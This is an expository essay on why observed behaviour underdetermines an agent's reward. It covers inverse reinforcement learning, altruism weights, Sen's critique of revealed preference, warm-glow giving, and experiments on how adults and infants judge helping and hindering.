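# Why behaviour does not reveal an agent's reward: telling helping, harming and manipulating apart

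## What does it mean to read an agent's reward off its behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer expresses a goal as a score, called the reward, and a program learns to act in ways that increase it. In IRL, an observer sees the actions and tries to work out the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with first stating the problem formally, in 2000. Researchers have since used IRL to interpret animal behaviour and to train machines on tasks that a person can demonstrate but whose goal is hard to specify.

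Economists had by then been inferring preferences from purchases for decades. In both fields, the inference often assumes that an act shows what its actor gets out of it. That is often a fair guess when someone is alone, but it is much less safe when others are around, because people also act for someone else's sake, at someone else's expense, or to get someone else to do something.

### Rewards, policies and games

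Every morning, Ruth makes either coffee or tea in her kitchen. The situation she finds there (what is in the cupboard, how much time she has) is the *state*, and making coffee and making tea are her *actions*. A *reward function* assigns a number to each pair of state and action, representing how much the agent values it. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Ruth's policy describes all of her behaviour, including what she would do on mornings when nobody is watching.

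A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, rewards and the rules by which one state leads to the next. "Markov" means that the probability of what comes next depends only on the present state and action. If the coffee has run out, how it ran out doesn't affect what happens next. The process also has a discount factor, γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1 and sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one.

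Because acts have consequences, Ruth has to weigh more than this morning's cup. The long-run value of an action, written Q, is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, V(s′) is the value the agent can expect from s′ onwards, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Suppose Ruth has enough beans for one more cup of coffee. Today coffee is worth 3 to her and tea 2. Tomorrow she has an early start, so coffee would be worth 5 and tea still 2. With γ at 0.9, and looking no further than tomorrow, coffee now has a long-run value of 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8, and tea now has 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5. So Ruth makes tea, although she would enjoy coffee more. Even with nobody else in the house, a single act is evidence about long-run value,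 and an observer still has to infer from it which option the agent likes better at that moment.

People do not pick the better option every time, and a useful model has to leave room for that. The usual device is *softmax choice*, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action grows with the exponential of its long-run value:

P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

The probability that Ruth chooses action a is exp(βQ(a)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the available actions. The number β sets how reliably she chooses the best one. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always chooses the best action. If one of two drinks has 1 point more long-run value than the other, she picks it 88% of the time when β is 2 and 62% of the time when β is 0.5.

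Now suppose Ruth has a flatmate, Colin, and each has a reward function. What the kitchen looks like tomorrow depends on what both of them do today. This is a *Markov game*, a model of several agents whose joint actions change a shared situation over time. Ruth's long-run value for making coffee is now an average over what Colin is likely to do. If each of them makes softmax choices given how the other behaves, the pair are in a *quantal response equilibrium*. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) starts from a rewardless Markov game, which is a Markov game with the reward functions left unspecified. An observer of Ruth and Colin is in much the same position, because she knows how the kitchen works and can watch what each of them does, but has to infer their reward functions.

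### From acts back to rewards

The softmax formula gives the probability that Ruth makes coffee, given what she values. The standard way for an observer to infer what she values from her choices is Bayes' rule. The observer lists the reward functions Ruth might have and gives each a prior probability. The observer then multiplies each prior by the probability of Ruth's actual choices under that reward function, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

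Suppose the cupboard is full, so today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's. The observer assumes that Ruth likes either coffee or tea better by 1 point, thinks the two equally likely, and takes β to be 2. Ruth makes coffee. The probability of that is 0.88 if she likes coffee better and 0.12 if she likes tea better, so the observer is now 88% confident that she likes coffee better. A second morning of coffee would raise this to 98%. If she made tea on the second morning instead, the two choices would cancel out and the observer would be back at 50%.

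The observer's starting beliefs also matter. If she had given the coffee hypothesis only a 20% chance, one cup would have raised it to 65%. If she had started at 50% but thought Ruth a careless chooser, with β at 0.5, one cup would have raised it to only 62%.

Inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour requires a rule that connects rewards to choices. Skalse and Abate call such a rule a *behavioural model*, and softmax is one of several in common use. They consider the usual models crude. Most assume that the agent does the best thing, with some noise, whereas a full account of how human preferences produce human behaviour would, they say, answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. They also point out that a person can have several reasons for doing the same thing, so more than one reward function will usually fit what the observer sees.

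How much that matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. Skalse and Abate distinguish between using it to help a machine copy a skilled person and using it to understand that person. Whether the reward matches the person's real motives matters little for copying, as long as it helps the machine do the task, but understanding the person requires a match. Economists had a version of this argument long before machine learning researchers did.

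### Revealed preference and Sen's objection

IRL is related to an older theory in economics, *revealed preference*. Paul Samuelson, who introduced it, wanted to derive the laws of demand from data on prices and quantities, because an economist can see what a shopper buys but not what she prefers. The encyclopedia entry *Revealed Preference* explains that prices and income determine which bundles of goods the shopper can afford. When she picks one of these bundles, the economist takes this to show that she prefers it to the others. Ian Little, in a 1949 remark quoted by Nuno Martins, thought this approach was more scientifically respectable than earlier ones because it explained consistent behaviour by referring only to behaviour.

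Revealed preference theory is stricter than IRL about conflicting choices. If a shopper takes x over y on Monday and y over x on Tuesday, the theorist has to conclude either that she is inconsistent or that her tastes have changed. An IRL observer with a softmax model only becomes less sure that she prefers x. Both methods produce a scale on which the chosen things tend to rank high. The observer may then be tempted to treat that scale as a measure of how well off the chooser is.

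The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked this last step, first in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and then in *Rational Fools* (1977). In the later essay, he argued that the approach presumes both too little and too much. It presumes too little because there are other ways to learn what someone prefers, such as asking her. It also presumes too much, since a choice can be a compromise among several considerations, and the chooser's own welfare may be only one of them.

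*Rational Fools* also explains why the mistake is easy to miss. A theorist who sees you choose x and reject y declares that you prefer x, and then defines your utility as a number that is higher for whatever you prefer. By that definition, you maximise your own utility unless your choices contradict each other. An egoist, an altruist and a class-conscious militant all come out as utility maximisers "in this enchanted world of definitions", as Sen puts it. The conclusion that everyone pursues their own interest follows from this definition of "utility", although it looks like a discovery about people. Sen grants that the theory has some content, because a person's choices could be inconsistent, but consistent choices are not evidence of selfishness.

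A blog post, *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), reproduces the passage that gives the essay its title. Sen complains that economists assign a person a single preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise what he thinks he ought to do and describe what he does. Sen says that a person who had no use for these distinctions would be "a bit of a fool".

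To distinguish them, Sen introduced two terms. *Sympathy* is concern for others that directly affects one's own welfare; his example is someone who feels sick at knowing that others are being tortured. *Commitment*, on his first definition, is choosing an act that one believes will leave one worse off than some available alternative. Ruth acts from sympathy if she makes coffee only because Colin's pleasure in it cheers her up. She acts from commitment if she makes it because she promised to, even though she would have been happier with tea.

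That definition doesn't cover cases where the act that keeps Ruth's promise is also the one she would enjoy most, a problem Peacock (2019) examines in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*. Sen widened the definition with a counterfactual test, under which Ruth's choice is a commitment if she would have made it even without expecting it to be best for her own welfare. Peacock concludes that the reason for the choice separates commitment from sympathy, since a committed choice may leave the chooser better off, worse off or exactly where she was. An observer would find it hard to tell the two apart, because the pot of coffee looks the same either way and the test depends on what Ruth would have done if her expectations had been different.

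Hédoin's *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'* discusses economists who consider Sen's criticism innocuous, especially once one accepts that revealed preference theory does not deny that people have motives. That seems right if the purpose is to predict how much coffee people will buy when the price rises, because a preference ordering can summarise choices well whatever lies behind them. But this defence requires giving up any claim about why people choose as they do, so it doesn't help an observer who wants to know what Ruth gets out of making coffee.

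### Intrinsic and effective reward

For agents that interact with others, Villin and Dimitrakakis distinguish two kinds of reward. An agent's *intrinsic reward* is what it gets from an outcome for itself, apart from any concern for others. The agent acts on its *effective reward*, which is its intrinsic reward plus the rewards of others, weighted by how much it cares about them. This weight, the *altruism level*, is positive for an agent inclined to help, zero for one that is indifferent and negative for one inclined to harm. The distinction is coarser than Sen's, since a positive weight could represent either sympathy or commitment, but it is enough to show where inferring reward from behaviour can go wrong.

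In another version of the kitchen example, the observer watches Ruth make a pot that Colin will share. Ruth prefers tea by half a point, Colin prefers coffee by a point and a half, and Ruth gives his enjoyment the same weight as her own. Her effective reward therefore favours coffee by 1 point, just as it would if she preferred coffee by 1 point and gave Colin's enjoyment no weight. With β = 2, she makes coffee 88% of the time in either case.

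If the observer sees five pots of coffee in a row and considers only her original two hypotheses, Bayes' rule will leave her more than 99.99% sure that Ruth likes coffee better, and she will be wrong. Her mistake was to leave out the true explanation, since her arithmetic and her value of β are both correct. If she had included it from the start and given all three hypotheses equal weight, the same five mornings would have nearly ruled out the selfish tea drinker and left the other two at about 50% each.

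The assumption under examination is that an effective reward inferred from behaviour is also the agent's intrinsic reward. Villin and Dimitrakakis call it "dangerously simplistic" to assume that an agent's actions directly reflect its personal rewards, because the same behaviour could come from a desire to help, to harm or to manipulate others. They mention a chess player who deliberately holds back. An observer who took her weak moves at face value would conclude that she plays badly or does not much care about winning, when she may be going easy on a beginner.

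The assumption survives because it is harmless in many cases. When an agent's actions affect nobody else, it has no other people's rewards to weigh, so its intrinsic and effective rewards are the same. If Ruth makes herself tea while Colin is away, the tea is decent evidence of her taste. Commitment can still hide a preference, since a person may keep a fast even when alone. The assumption also does little damage when the aim is only to copy behaviour under unchanged conditions. A machine that learned from those five mornings would make coffee, which would be fine as long as Ruth and Colin shared the pot. If Colin moved out, the error would show, because the machine would keep making coffee even though Ruth prefers tea.

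## How can one act come from a wish to help, to harm or to manipulate?

Ruth may have made the coffee because she likes it herself or out of regard for Colin. An observer who allows for regard should also allow for ill will, since people sometimes pay to make others worse off. Ruth might also be indifferent to Colin's morning and make his favourite drink because she wants to borrow his car. A single number can represent either regard or ill will, but not her plan to borrow the car.

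### The altruism scale

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer proposed a scale for the weight a person places on the welfare of others relative to their own. This weight is the altruism level, λ. For two neighbours, Ada and Ben, Ada's effective reward is

R_A = r_A + λ · r_B

where r_A is what Ada gets from an outcome for herself and r_B is what Ben gets from it. At λ = 1, Ada counts a gain to Ben as much as an equal gain to herself. At λ = 0 she ignores him. At λ = −1, a loss to Ben is worth as much to her as an equal gain of her own. The scale carries on in both directions, so an Ada with λ = 3 would give up two points of her own to get Ben one.

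Villin and Dimitrakakis point out that two familiar kinds of game are special cases. If Ada and Ben both have λ = 1, both try to maximise the total r_A + r_B, so they are in effect a team. If both have λ = −1, their effective rewards always add up to zero, so each can gain only at the other's expense. In larger groups, λ applies to the average of the other agents' rewards.

Psychologists use much the same categories to study *social value orientation*, which is how people weigh their own outcomes against those of others. UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values* describes a test with 24 scenarios. A cooperative person tries to maximise the joint outcome (λ = 1), an individualistic person her own outcome (λ = 0) and a competitive person her lead over the other person (λ = −1). The test also classes some people as altruists, who concentrate on the other person's outcome. If an altruist disregards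 her own outcome entirely, the formula can only approximate her with a very large λ.

The negative half of the scale helps to explain how people bargain. In the ultimatum game, one player demands a share of $10, and the other either accepts what is left or refuses, in which case neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about her own money would accept any offer above zero, yet Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, notes that responders turn down many demands that would leave them 30% or more of the total. Under the formula, giving up $3 to deny someone else $7 makes sense only if 3 + 7λ is below zero, so λ must be below about −0.43.

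Levine first considered a model in which each player has a fixed weight. From the refusals, he calculated how spiteful the players had to be. Since the players making the demands came from the same population, he could also calculate what they ought to demand. The model failed because this was substantially more than they did demand. He therefore let a player's weight depend on how altruistic or spiteful she believes her opponent to be. A fairly kind person may then refuse an offer because she takes the large demand as a sign of a spiteful opponent. Villin and Dimitrakakis leave this out for simplicity and give each agent the same λ towards everyone. An observer who did the same could wrongly conclude from one angry refusal that a person is spiteful.

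Still, some people seem willing to pay to make others worse off. Andreoni and Miller tested for jealousy and spite by offering subjects choices in which both players' payoffs rose together, and found that 23% did not always want more for both. Most people seem to give a stranger's payoff a small positive weight. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) estimate that people typically weight their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's, which corresponds very roughly to a λ of 0.11.

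### Why manipulation is not on the scale

Suppose Ada does Ben a favour because she wants him to lend her a key. His pleasure in the favour matters to her only because it makes him more likely to lend it, so her λ may be zero.

Kindness and spite change Ada's effective reward, R. Manipulation can leave R unchanged and act through the other part of an action's long-run value, the value of the situation it leads to, which depends partly on what Ben does next. Here, manipulation means acting on another person's beliefs or choices because the resulting change benefits the actor. It can occur at any altruism level, so Ada could do Ben a favour for the sake of the key whether she is fond of him or detests him.

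This definition is broader than everyday usage. Philosophers dispute whether manipulation must be covert and whether it must harm its target. Many tricks stop working once the target notices them, which suggests that secrecy is essential, but a guilt trip can work on someone who recognises it. A woman might manipulate a friend into seeing a doctor and leave him better off, although some would say that she still wronged him. The broad definition leaves both disputes open, but it also includes behaviour few people would object to, such as a waiter's friendliness to a customer who might tip.

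Much ordinary kindness fits the definition. The psychologist Batson (1991) observes that we may do a friend a favour because we don't want to lose the friendship or because we expect a favour in return. He asks whether anyone ever helps without some prospect of benefit to themselves, however subtle.

Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2021) also found a single weight too limited when they tried to build robots that interact socially. In an earlier version of their model, each robot had its own goal and one coefficient for its concern with another robot's goal, so it could only help or hinder. A sociological theory of face-to-face interaction also includes competition, coercion and exchange. To model these in *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (Markov decision processes), they had to make a robot's reward depend on what it thinks the other robot intends. They note that competing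 with someone who means to cooperate with you is very different from competing with someone who means to stop you.

Their version of exchange comes closest to Ada's plan, but in an exchange each robot takes on a small share of the other's goal, enough to do it a favour when that doesn't set back its own goal much. Ada only has to predict how Ben will respond and doesn't need to take on any of his goals.

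The robots must also estimate what the others want. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that agents already know each other's intrinsic rewards, which is reasonable for people who know each other well. But Ada could be wrong about what is good for Ben, so kindness and malice can lead her to the same act.

### Four reasons to push a boulder

A boulder blocks Ben's path to a flower. Ada can push it aside, and if she does, Ben will reach the flower. The push itself lowers her reward by 1, while doing nothing gives her a reward of 0. (The boulder and the flower come from a maze that Ullman and colleagues used to study how people recognise helping.) An observer sees Ada push the boulder and wonders why.

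One possible explanation, the taste account, is that Ada simply likes the path better without a boulder on it. Moving it is worth 2 to her, minus 1 for the push, so the push has a net value of +1 regardless of how it affects Ben.

On the help account, the flower is worth 2 to Ben, and Ada counts his gain in full (λ = 1). The push is therefore worth 1 × 2 − 1 = +1 to her.

On the harm account, Ada has λ = −1. She believes the flower will give Ben a rash, which makes it worth −2 to him. The two minus signs cancel, so the push is worth (−1) × (−2) − 1 = +1 to her.

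Finally, Ada may want the key to Ben's boathouse (the key account). The key is worth 4 to her, and she thinks that moving the boulder will win Ben's trust and raise by 0.5 the chance that he lends it to her. With λ = 0 and ignoring the discount for waiting, the push is worth 0.5 × 4 − 1 = +1.

With β = 1, a net value of +1 gives a probability of e/(e + 1), or 0.73, that Ada pushes. All four accounts therefore predict the push equally well. When the observer applies Bayes' rule, she multiplies every prior by 0.73 and rescales, which leaves the priors unchanged. If she thought before the push that help was 40% likely, she should still think so afterwards. A hundred more pushes in the same circumstances wouldn't change this, and neither would a different value of β, because it would change all four probabilities by the same amount.

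What happens to Ben doesn't reveal Ada's motive either. If he gets a rash, Ada may have planned it, or she may have mistakenly thought the flower was good for him. The push depends on λ multiplied by what Ada believes the flower is worth to Ben, and a product of +2 can come from two positive numbers or two negative ones.

Defining motives by their results hides the differences between them. Villin and Dimitrakakis quote a definition of altruism from psychology as "any behavior that increases another person's welfare". If the flower benefits Ben, Ada's push is altruistic by this definition on all four accounts, including the one where she was trying to hurt him.

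The accounts can also be mixed. If Ada gets 1 point from a clear path and has λ = 0.5, she gets another point from Ben's flower, and her total after the cost is again +1. There are infinitely many such mixtures, and it is a mathematical question how many of them unlimited data could rule out.

### Changing the circumstances

The four accounts give different reasons why the push pays. If one of those reasons disappears, they no longer predict the same thing.

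Suppose Ben is away, and will neither reach the flower nor find out who moved the boulder. Nothing changes under the taste account. Under the other three, Ada would lose 1 by moving the boulder and gain nothing, so the probability that she moves it is 0.27.

Now suppose Ben is at home but has lost the key for good, and Ada knows it. The explanation involving the key then no longer gives a reason for the push, but the other explanations still do.

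In the last test, Ben is at home with the key in his pocket, and Ada learns that the flower is good for him and worth 2. If she wants to help, she believed this already. If she wants to harm him, the push is now worth (−1) × 2 − 1 = −3, and the probability falls to 0.05. The probabilities that Ada pushes are:

| Account | Original situation | Ben is away | The key is gone | Ada learns the flower is good for Ben |
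|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Help | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Harm | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Key | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

No two rows are the same, so the three tests together separate all four accounts. The observer needs Ben's absence to tell help from taste, the lost key to tell help from a bid for Ben's trust, and the news about the flower to tell help from harm.

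One round of tests would still leave plenty of doubt, because Ada's choices are noisy. Suppose the observer first gives each account a probability of 25%, and Ada then leaves the boulder alone while Ben is away but pushes it in the other two tests. The probability of the help account rises to 56%. If she made the same choices in three rounds, it would rise to 91%. These figures assume that Ada notices the change each time, that nothing else relevant changes with it, and that she isn't choosing with the observer in mind.

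Experimental economists build such changes into their designs. In the games that Stanley and colleagues used, one player chose between two pairs of payoffs, each with an amount for herself and an amount for someone else, who had no say. The recipient couldn't respond within the round, so the chooser couldn't hope for an immediate favour in return. But players met the same partner over several rounds and sometimes swapped roles, so a chooser could still have been generous in the hope of generosity later.

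Stanley and colleagues point out that, even with strategic motives removed, a person might choose the same payoffs out of generosity, guilt, a wish to come out ahead or indifference. The usual version of the game, in which one player divides a fixed sum, makes these motives harder to separate. If she keeps $7 of $10 instead of $8, the other player gets a dollar more and the gap between them shrinks by two, so the observer can't tell whether she cares about the other player or dislikes inequality. The remedy was to vary the two payoffs independently. Offered either 3 points each or 3 for herself and 5 for the other player, she would take the first if she cared only about equality and the second if she cared only about the other player's payoff.

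The observer's model needs a separate term for each of these motives. Stanley and colleagues warn that without a term for altruism, an observer will interpret concern for others as a dislike of inequality. Similarly, an observer whose model of Ada had only λ would explain a push for the sake of the key by giving Ada a λ of 1, and would wrongly expect her to keep pushing after the key was gone.

### Warm glow

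Charity is a more serious example of the taste account, which may seem contrived because few people have strong feelings about boulders. The economist James Andreoni proposed that donors get a "warm glow" from giving, on top of any satisfaction they take in the good the charity does, and he formalised the idea in *Giving with Impure Altruism* (1989). A donor who gives only for the warm glow finds the act itself rewarding, so giving belongs in her intrinsic reward even though someone else benefits.

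Andreoni was responding to a failed prediction. A purely altruistic donor cares how much the charity receives in total, not who pays. If the government taxes her a dollar and passes it on to the charity, she should give a dollar less, which economists call complete *crowding out*. But *Charitable Giving*, a survey by Andreoni (2007), reports that most studies find crowding out is quite small and often near zero. In a large economy, pure altruists would also leave nearly all the giving to others, whereas almost 70% of American households report giving to charity.

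Suppose a donor has $40 and other people have already given her charity $10. If she is a pure altruist who wants the charity to end up with half of that $50, she gives $15. If she gives only for the warm glow, and always gives 37.5% of what she has, she also gives $15. An observer can't infer her motive from this gift, but the two motives would lead to different gifts if the government took $1 from her and gave it to the charity. The total would still be $50, so the altruist would still want the charity to have $25 and would cut her gift to $14. The warm-glow donor would have $39 left and would give about $14.63.

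In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014) paired each participant with a child whose home had suffered extensive fire damage. Participants could give money to the Red Cross to buy books for the child. The only other contribution came from the experimenters, so they controlled exactly how much others gave. Moving a dollar from the participant to the child's fund reduced the participant's own gift by an average of 97 cents when the experimenters gave little and 82 cents when they gave a lot.

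The drop from 97 to 82 is what we would expect if people give from both altruism and warm glow. As others give more, the child's need becomes less pressing, which weakens the altruistic reason to give but leaves the warm glow. A single test could have misled Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues, who say they would have concluded that people give from pure altruism if they had tested only at the low level.

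The estimated strength of warm glow was less than a twentieth of that of altruism, and only 9% of participants gave for warm glow alone. The setting probably favoured altruism, since each participant was thinking about one child with no other donors, and Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues don't claim that altruism explains giving to every kind of charity. For large charities, Andreoni argues that when huge numbers of people already give, the temptation to leave the giving to them is so strong that the pleasure of giving must be the main reason to give any more.

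Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. People who like a charity may both donate to it and elect officials who fund it, which makes crowding out look smaller than it is. Payne, whose work Andreoni reviews, tried to correct for this, and her estimate of crowding out rose from about zero to about 50%. But charities also cut back on fundraising after they receive a government grant. Donations may then fall because fewer people are asked to give, and an observer could mistake that fall for a sign of altruism.

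Warm glow is also harder to detect than a dislike of boulders. If Ada pushes the boulder because she enjoys doing Ben a favour, she probably won't push it when he is away, and in all three tests she will look like someone who wants to help him. The observer needs another test, such as having a passer-by offer to move the boulder for her. Ada can accept if she only wants Ben to have his flower, but she will push the boulder herself if she wants to be the one who does the favour.

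The term also covers quite different motives. In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990), Andreoni lists social pressure, guilt and sympathy alongside the glow, and EconPort's *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow* adds prestige, friendship and respect. A donor who gives for prestige needs other people to know about it, which makes her more like Ada, who wants the boathouse key. Some donors do seem to care who knows. Andreoni cites laboratory studies in which revealing givers' identities and roughly how much they gave could increase donations.

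### Is self-interest the simpler explanation?

Someone could accept all of this and still say that the observer should assume a selfish taste until she has reason not to, because the simpler explanation seems more likely to be right, other things being equal. The taste account needs only one number, the value Ada puts on a clear path. The help account needs both λ and Ada's belief about what the flower is worth to Ben.

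That may be a good reason to give the taste account a high prior probability, but the push itself doesn't support it. If the observer starts with 70% on taste and 10% on each of the others, she should still have 70% on taste after she sees Ada push. Seeing what Ada does when Ben is away is more informative. If Ben goes away and Ada leaves the boulder alone, the probability of the taste account falls to 46%, and if the same thing happens again, it falls to 24%.

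The taste account also gets more complicated as the observer sees more situations. To explain why Ada moves boulders for Ben but not when he is away, its defender has to add that she likes clear paths only when Ben is around to use them. A single altruism level could explain the boulder and many other choices.

After estimating from the ultimatum game how altruism and spite vary among people, Levine turned to a game in which two players take turns to grab a pot of money or pass. Whoever grabs gets 80% of the pot. Passing doubles the pot and gives the other player the next move, except in the last round, when a pass ends the game. Selfish players who expect each other to be selfish should grab immediately, but only 8% did. Many passed even in the last round, which gives money away. Levine used the last round to estimate how altruistic the altruists were, and could then largely explain play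 in the earlier rounds without further adjustments.

In a market experiment where players had little opportunity to help or hurt each other, his model made the same predictions as a model of pure selfishness. Results like this may partly explain why self-interest is such a popular assumption. Murphy and Ackermann write in *Social Value Orientation* that it is "precise and powerful but is often simply wrong".

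A better argument for leaning towards self-interest is that people seem to care much more about their own payoffs than about a stranger's. The estimate by Stanley and colleagues implies a λ of roughly 0.11. At that value, a flower worth 2 to Ben would add only 0.22 to the value of the push, and Ada would push just 31% of the time. The flower would have to be worth 18 to him for the help account to explain the push as well as the taste account does. So the observer has good reason to doubt that Ada is helping if she and Ben are strangers. Because the estimate is for strangers, it is much weaker evidence if they are old friends.

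Even an observer who was certain that Ada is selfish would be left with two explanations for her act, because λ is zero whether she likes a clear path or wants the boathouse key. Ben needs to know which explanation is right if he is deciding whether to lend her the key.

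## How well do people tell helping from hindering by watching?

People judge each other's motives within seconds and from very little evidence, so Ben probably won't work through four hypotheses before he makes up his mind about Ada. Adults who watch a short film of moving geometric shapes will readily say that one shape is helping, hindering or protecting another. These judgements might come from something like the observer's calculation or from a shortcut that usually gives the same answer, but either way they might be wrong.

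### Helping and hindering in a maze

In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) compared two explanations of how people judge whether one agent is helping or hindering another. They made 24 animated scenarios set in a maze with a flower and a tree. A character called Small wants to reach one of the two. A bigger character, Large, may want to reach one of them too, or may want to help or hinder Small. Large can push Small and, in half the scenarios, can also push a boulder. Small can't push anything, and about 40% of his moves fail.

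When Large is out to help or hinder, his reward is

R_L = ρ · E[R_S] − c

where E[R_S] is the reward that Large expects Small to get, and c is the cost of Large's own action (1 for a move and 0.1 for staying put). The number ρ does the same job as the altruism level λ, for an agent whose only interest of his own is to save effort. Large has either a goal of this kind or an object he wants to reach, never a mixture.

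The model infers Large's goal by running a planning program in reverse. For each of the four possible goals (flower, tree, help, hinder), the program calculates how well each move would serve it, given what Small is likely to do. The model starts with all four goals equally likely, then uses softmax choice and Bayes' rule to infer the goal from Large's actual moves, as the observer did with Ruth's coffee. Small's goal is also unknown, so the model has to infer both characters' goals together. In one scenario, Large moves the boulder off Small's shortest path to the flower, pushes him onto the flower and leaves him there. These moves would be a strange way for Large to get to the tree, but they make sense if he wants to help and Small wants the flower.

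Twenty adults watched each scenario four times, three times cut short and once in full, for a total of 96 clips. After each clip they judged which of the four goals Large had and rated their confidence. Ullman and colleagues measured how closely the average judgements correlated with the predictions of the planning model and of a rival model that used ten visual cues, such as how far Large was from Small and whether that distance was changing. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's probabilities rose and fell in exact proportion to people's judgements.

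| Judgements compared | Planning model | Visual-cue model |
|---|---|---|
| All four goals | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Helping or hindering, within social goals | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| All four goals, full videos only | 0.97 | 0.77 |

The two models' overall figures are close because cues work well for object goals. A character who wants the tree usually gets nearer to it. Cues also separate social goals from object goals as well as planning does (0.84 for both models), probably because helping and hindering both tend to take Large away from the flower and the tree. But the cue model fails to tell helping from hindering. In many clips where people were sure which they were seeing, the model gave each about a 50% chance.

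The cue model gives each cue a fixed weight, but the same cue can accompany either helping or hindering. Large has to get close to Small both to help him and to get in his way, and pushing a boulder out of a doorway covers about as much ground as pushing it in. A shove towards the flower helps Small if he wants the flower and hinders him if he wants the tree, but the cue model can't count it differently in the two cases. In scenario 6, Large wanders over both objects, then steps off one of them and blocks Small's way. This was strong evidence of hindering for both people and the planning model, while the cue model still gave no clear answer eight frames later.

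The cue model's respectable overall score is also partly due to overfitting, because its weights came from a regression on the participants' judgements. When Ullman and colleagues fitted it to the scenarios without a moving boulder and tested it on those with one, the correlation fell to 0.42. When they swapped the two sets, it was 0.36. They also tuned the planning model by choosing parameter ranges that fitted the clips well, but that model was far less flexible.

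People's judgements differed from the planning model's in scenario 5. Small is in a doorway, very close to the flower. Large comes up from below, pushes him one step towards it and goes off to the tree. People took this as strong evidence of helping. Under the planning model it was not, because Small was about to reach the flower anyway and Large could have saved himself the effort by staying put. People may have been too quick to read the push as kind, or the model's definition of helping may be too narrow, since people do help when it makes little difference. Ullman and colleagues mention a similar gap in the opposite case, where people help someone towards a goal that he will almost certainly never reach.

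The experiment can't show who was right about scenario 5, because Ullman and colleagues drew the scenarios themselves and Large had no actual motive. The correlation of 0.97 measures how closely people's judgements match the planning model's, not whether they are correct. Participants also had only four answers to choose from, and none was manipulation, so someone who suspected that Large was doing Small a favour to get something out of him would have had to answer "help". The instructions said that both characters knew where everything was, so Large could not be mistaken about the maze either.

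### Do infants prefer helpers?

*Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007) found signs that babies of 6 and 10 months can tell helping from hindering, which depends on working backwards from someone's actions to their goal. The babies watched a character try and fail to climb a hill. A helper then pushed the climber up, or a hinderer pushed it down. Given a choice between the two, 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Babies also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer.

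As in the maze, a visual cue might be enough to explain the result. In the original films, the climber bounced after the helper got it to the top. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012) argues that babies like whichever character they associate with the bouncing. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) compared the bouncing with a social cue, whether the climber looked towards the top of the hill, and concluded that the climber's gaze drives the preference. That would fit an account based on goals, because pushing the climber up hardly helps it if it doesn't seem to want to go up.

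A more serious problem is that other laboratories have often failed to find the preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) ran their study, *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. That sample is too small to rule out a modest preference. ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories, then ran the hill experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents and reported the result in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. They tested 1,018 infants and analysed the results of 567, aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months. In the social version, 49.34% preferred the helper, about what chance would produce. In a control version, where the characters pushed an object with no goals of its own, 55.85% preferred the one that pushed it up, which did not differ reliably from chance either.

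The ManyBabies researchers take this as evidence against the preference in the hill experiment, and conclude that it is weaker than the early studies suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist. Their result is hard to dismiss because they tested so many infants, although they had to exclude nearly half of them. Infants could still show a preference in other ways. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) reports that infants looked more at a helper than at a hinderer in a scene with a ball instead of a hill. Looking may be a less noisy measure than a single grab at a toy, and earlier research suggests that the ball scene produces a larger effect. Even so, these infants had difficulty with characters who, like most people, sometimes helped and sometimes hindered.

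Even if infants like helpers, they might not know why the helpers helped. To find out what infants infer, researchers have studied what infants expect to happen next, on the principle that they look longer at something that surprises them.

Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, showed 14- and 15-month-olds one character who helped a target up a hill and another who pushed it back down. The same target then needed a wall moved. Infants looked for an average of 20.9 seconds when the hinderer moved it and 17.2 seconds when the helper did, a moderate difference (0.45 standard deviations). When a new target needed the wall moved, the times were nearly equal, at 19.4 and 19.6 seconds. The infants seem to have concluded that the helper cared about that particular target, not that the helper was generally helpful.

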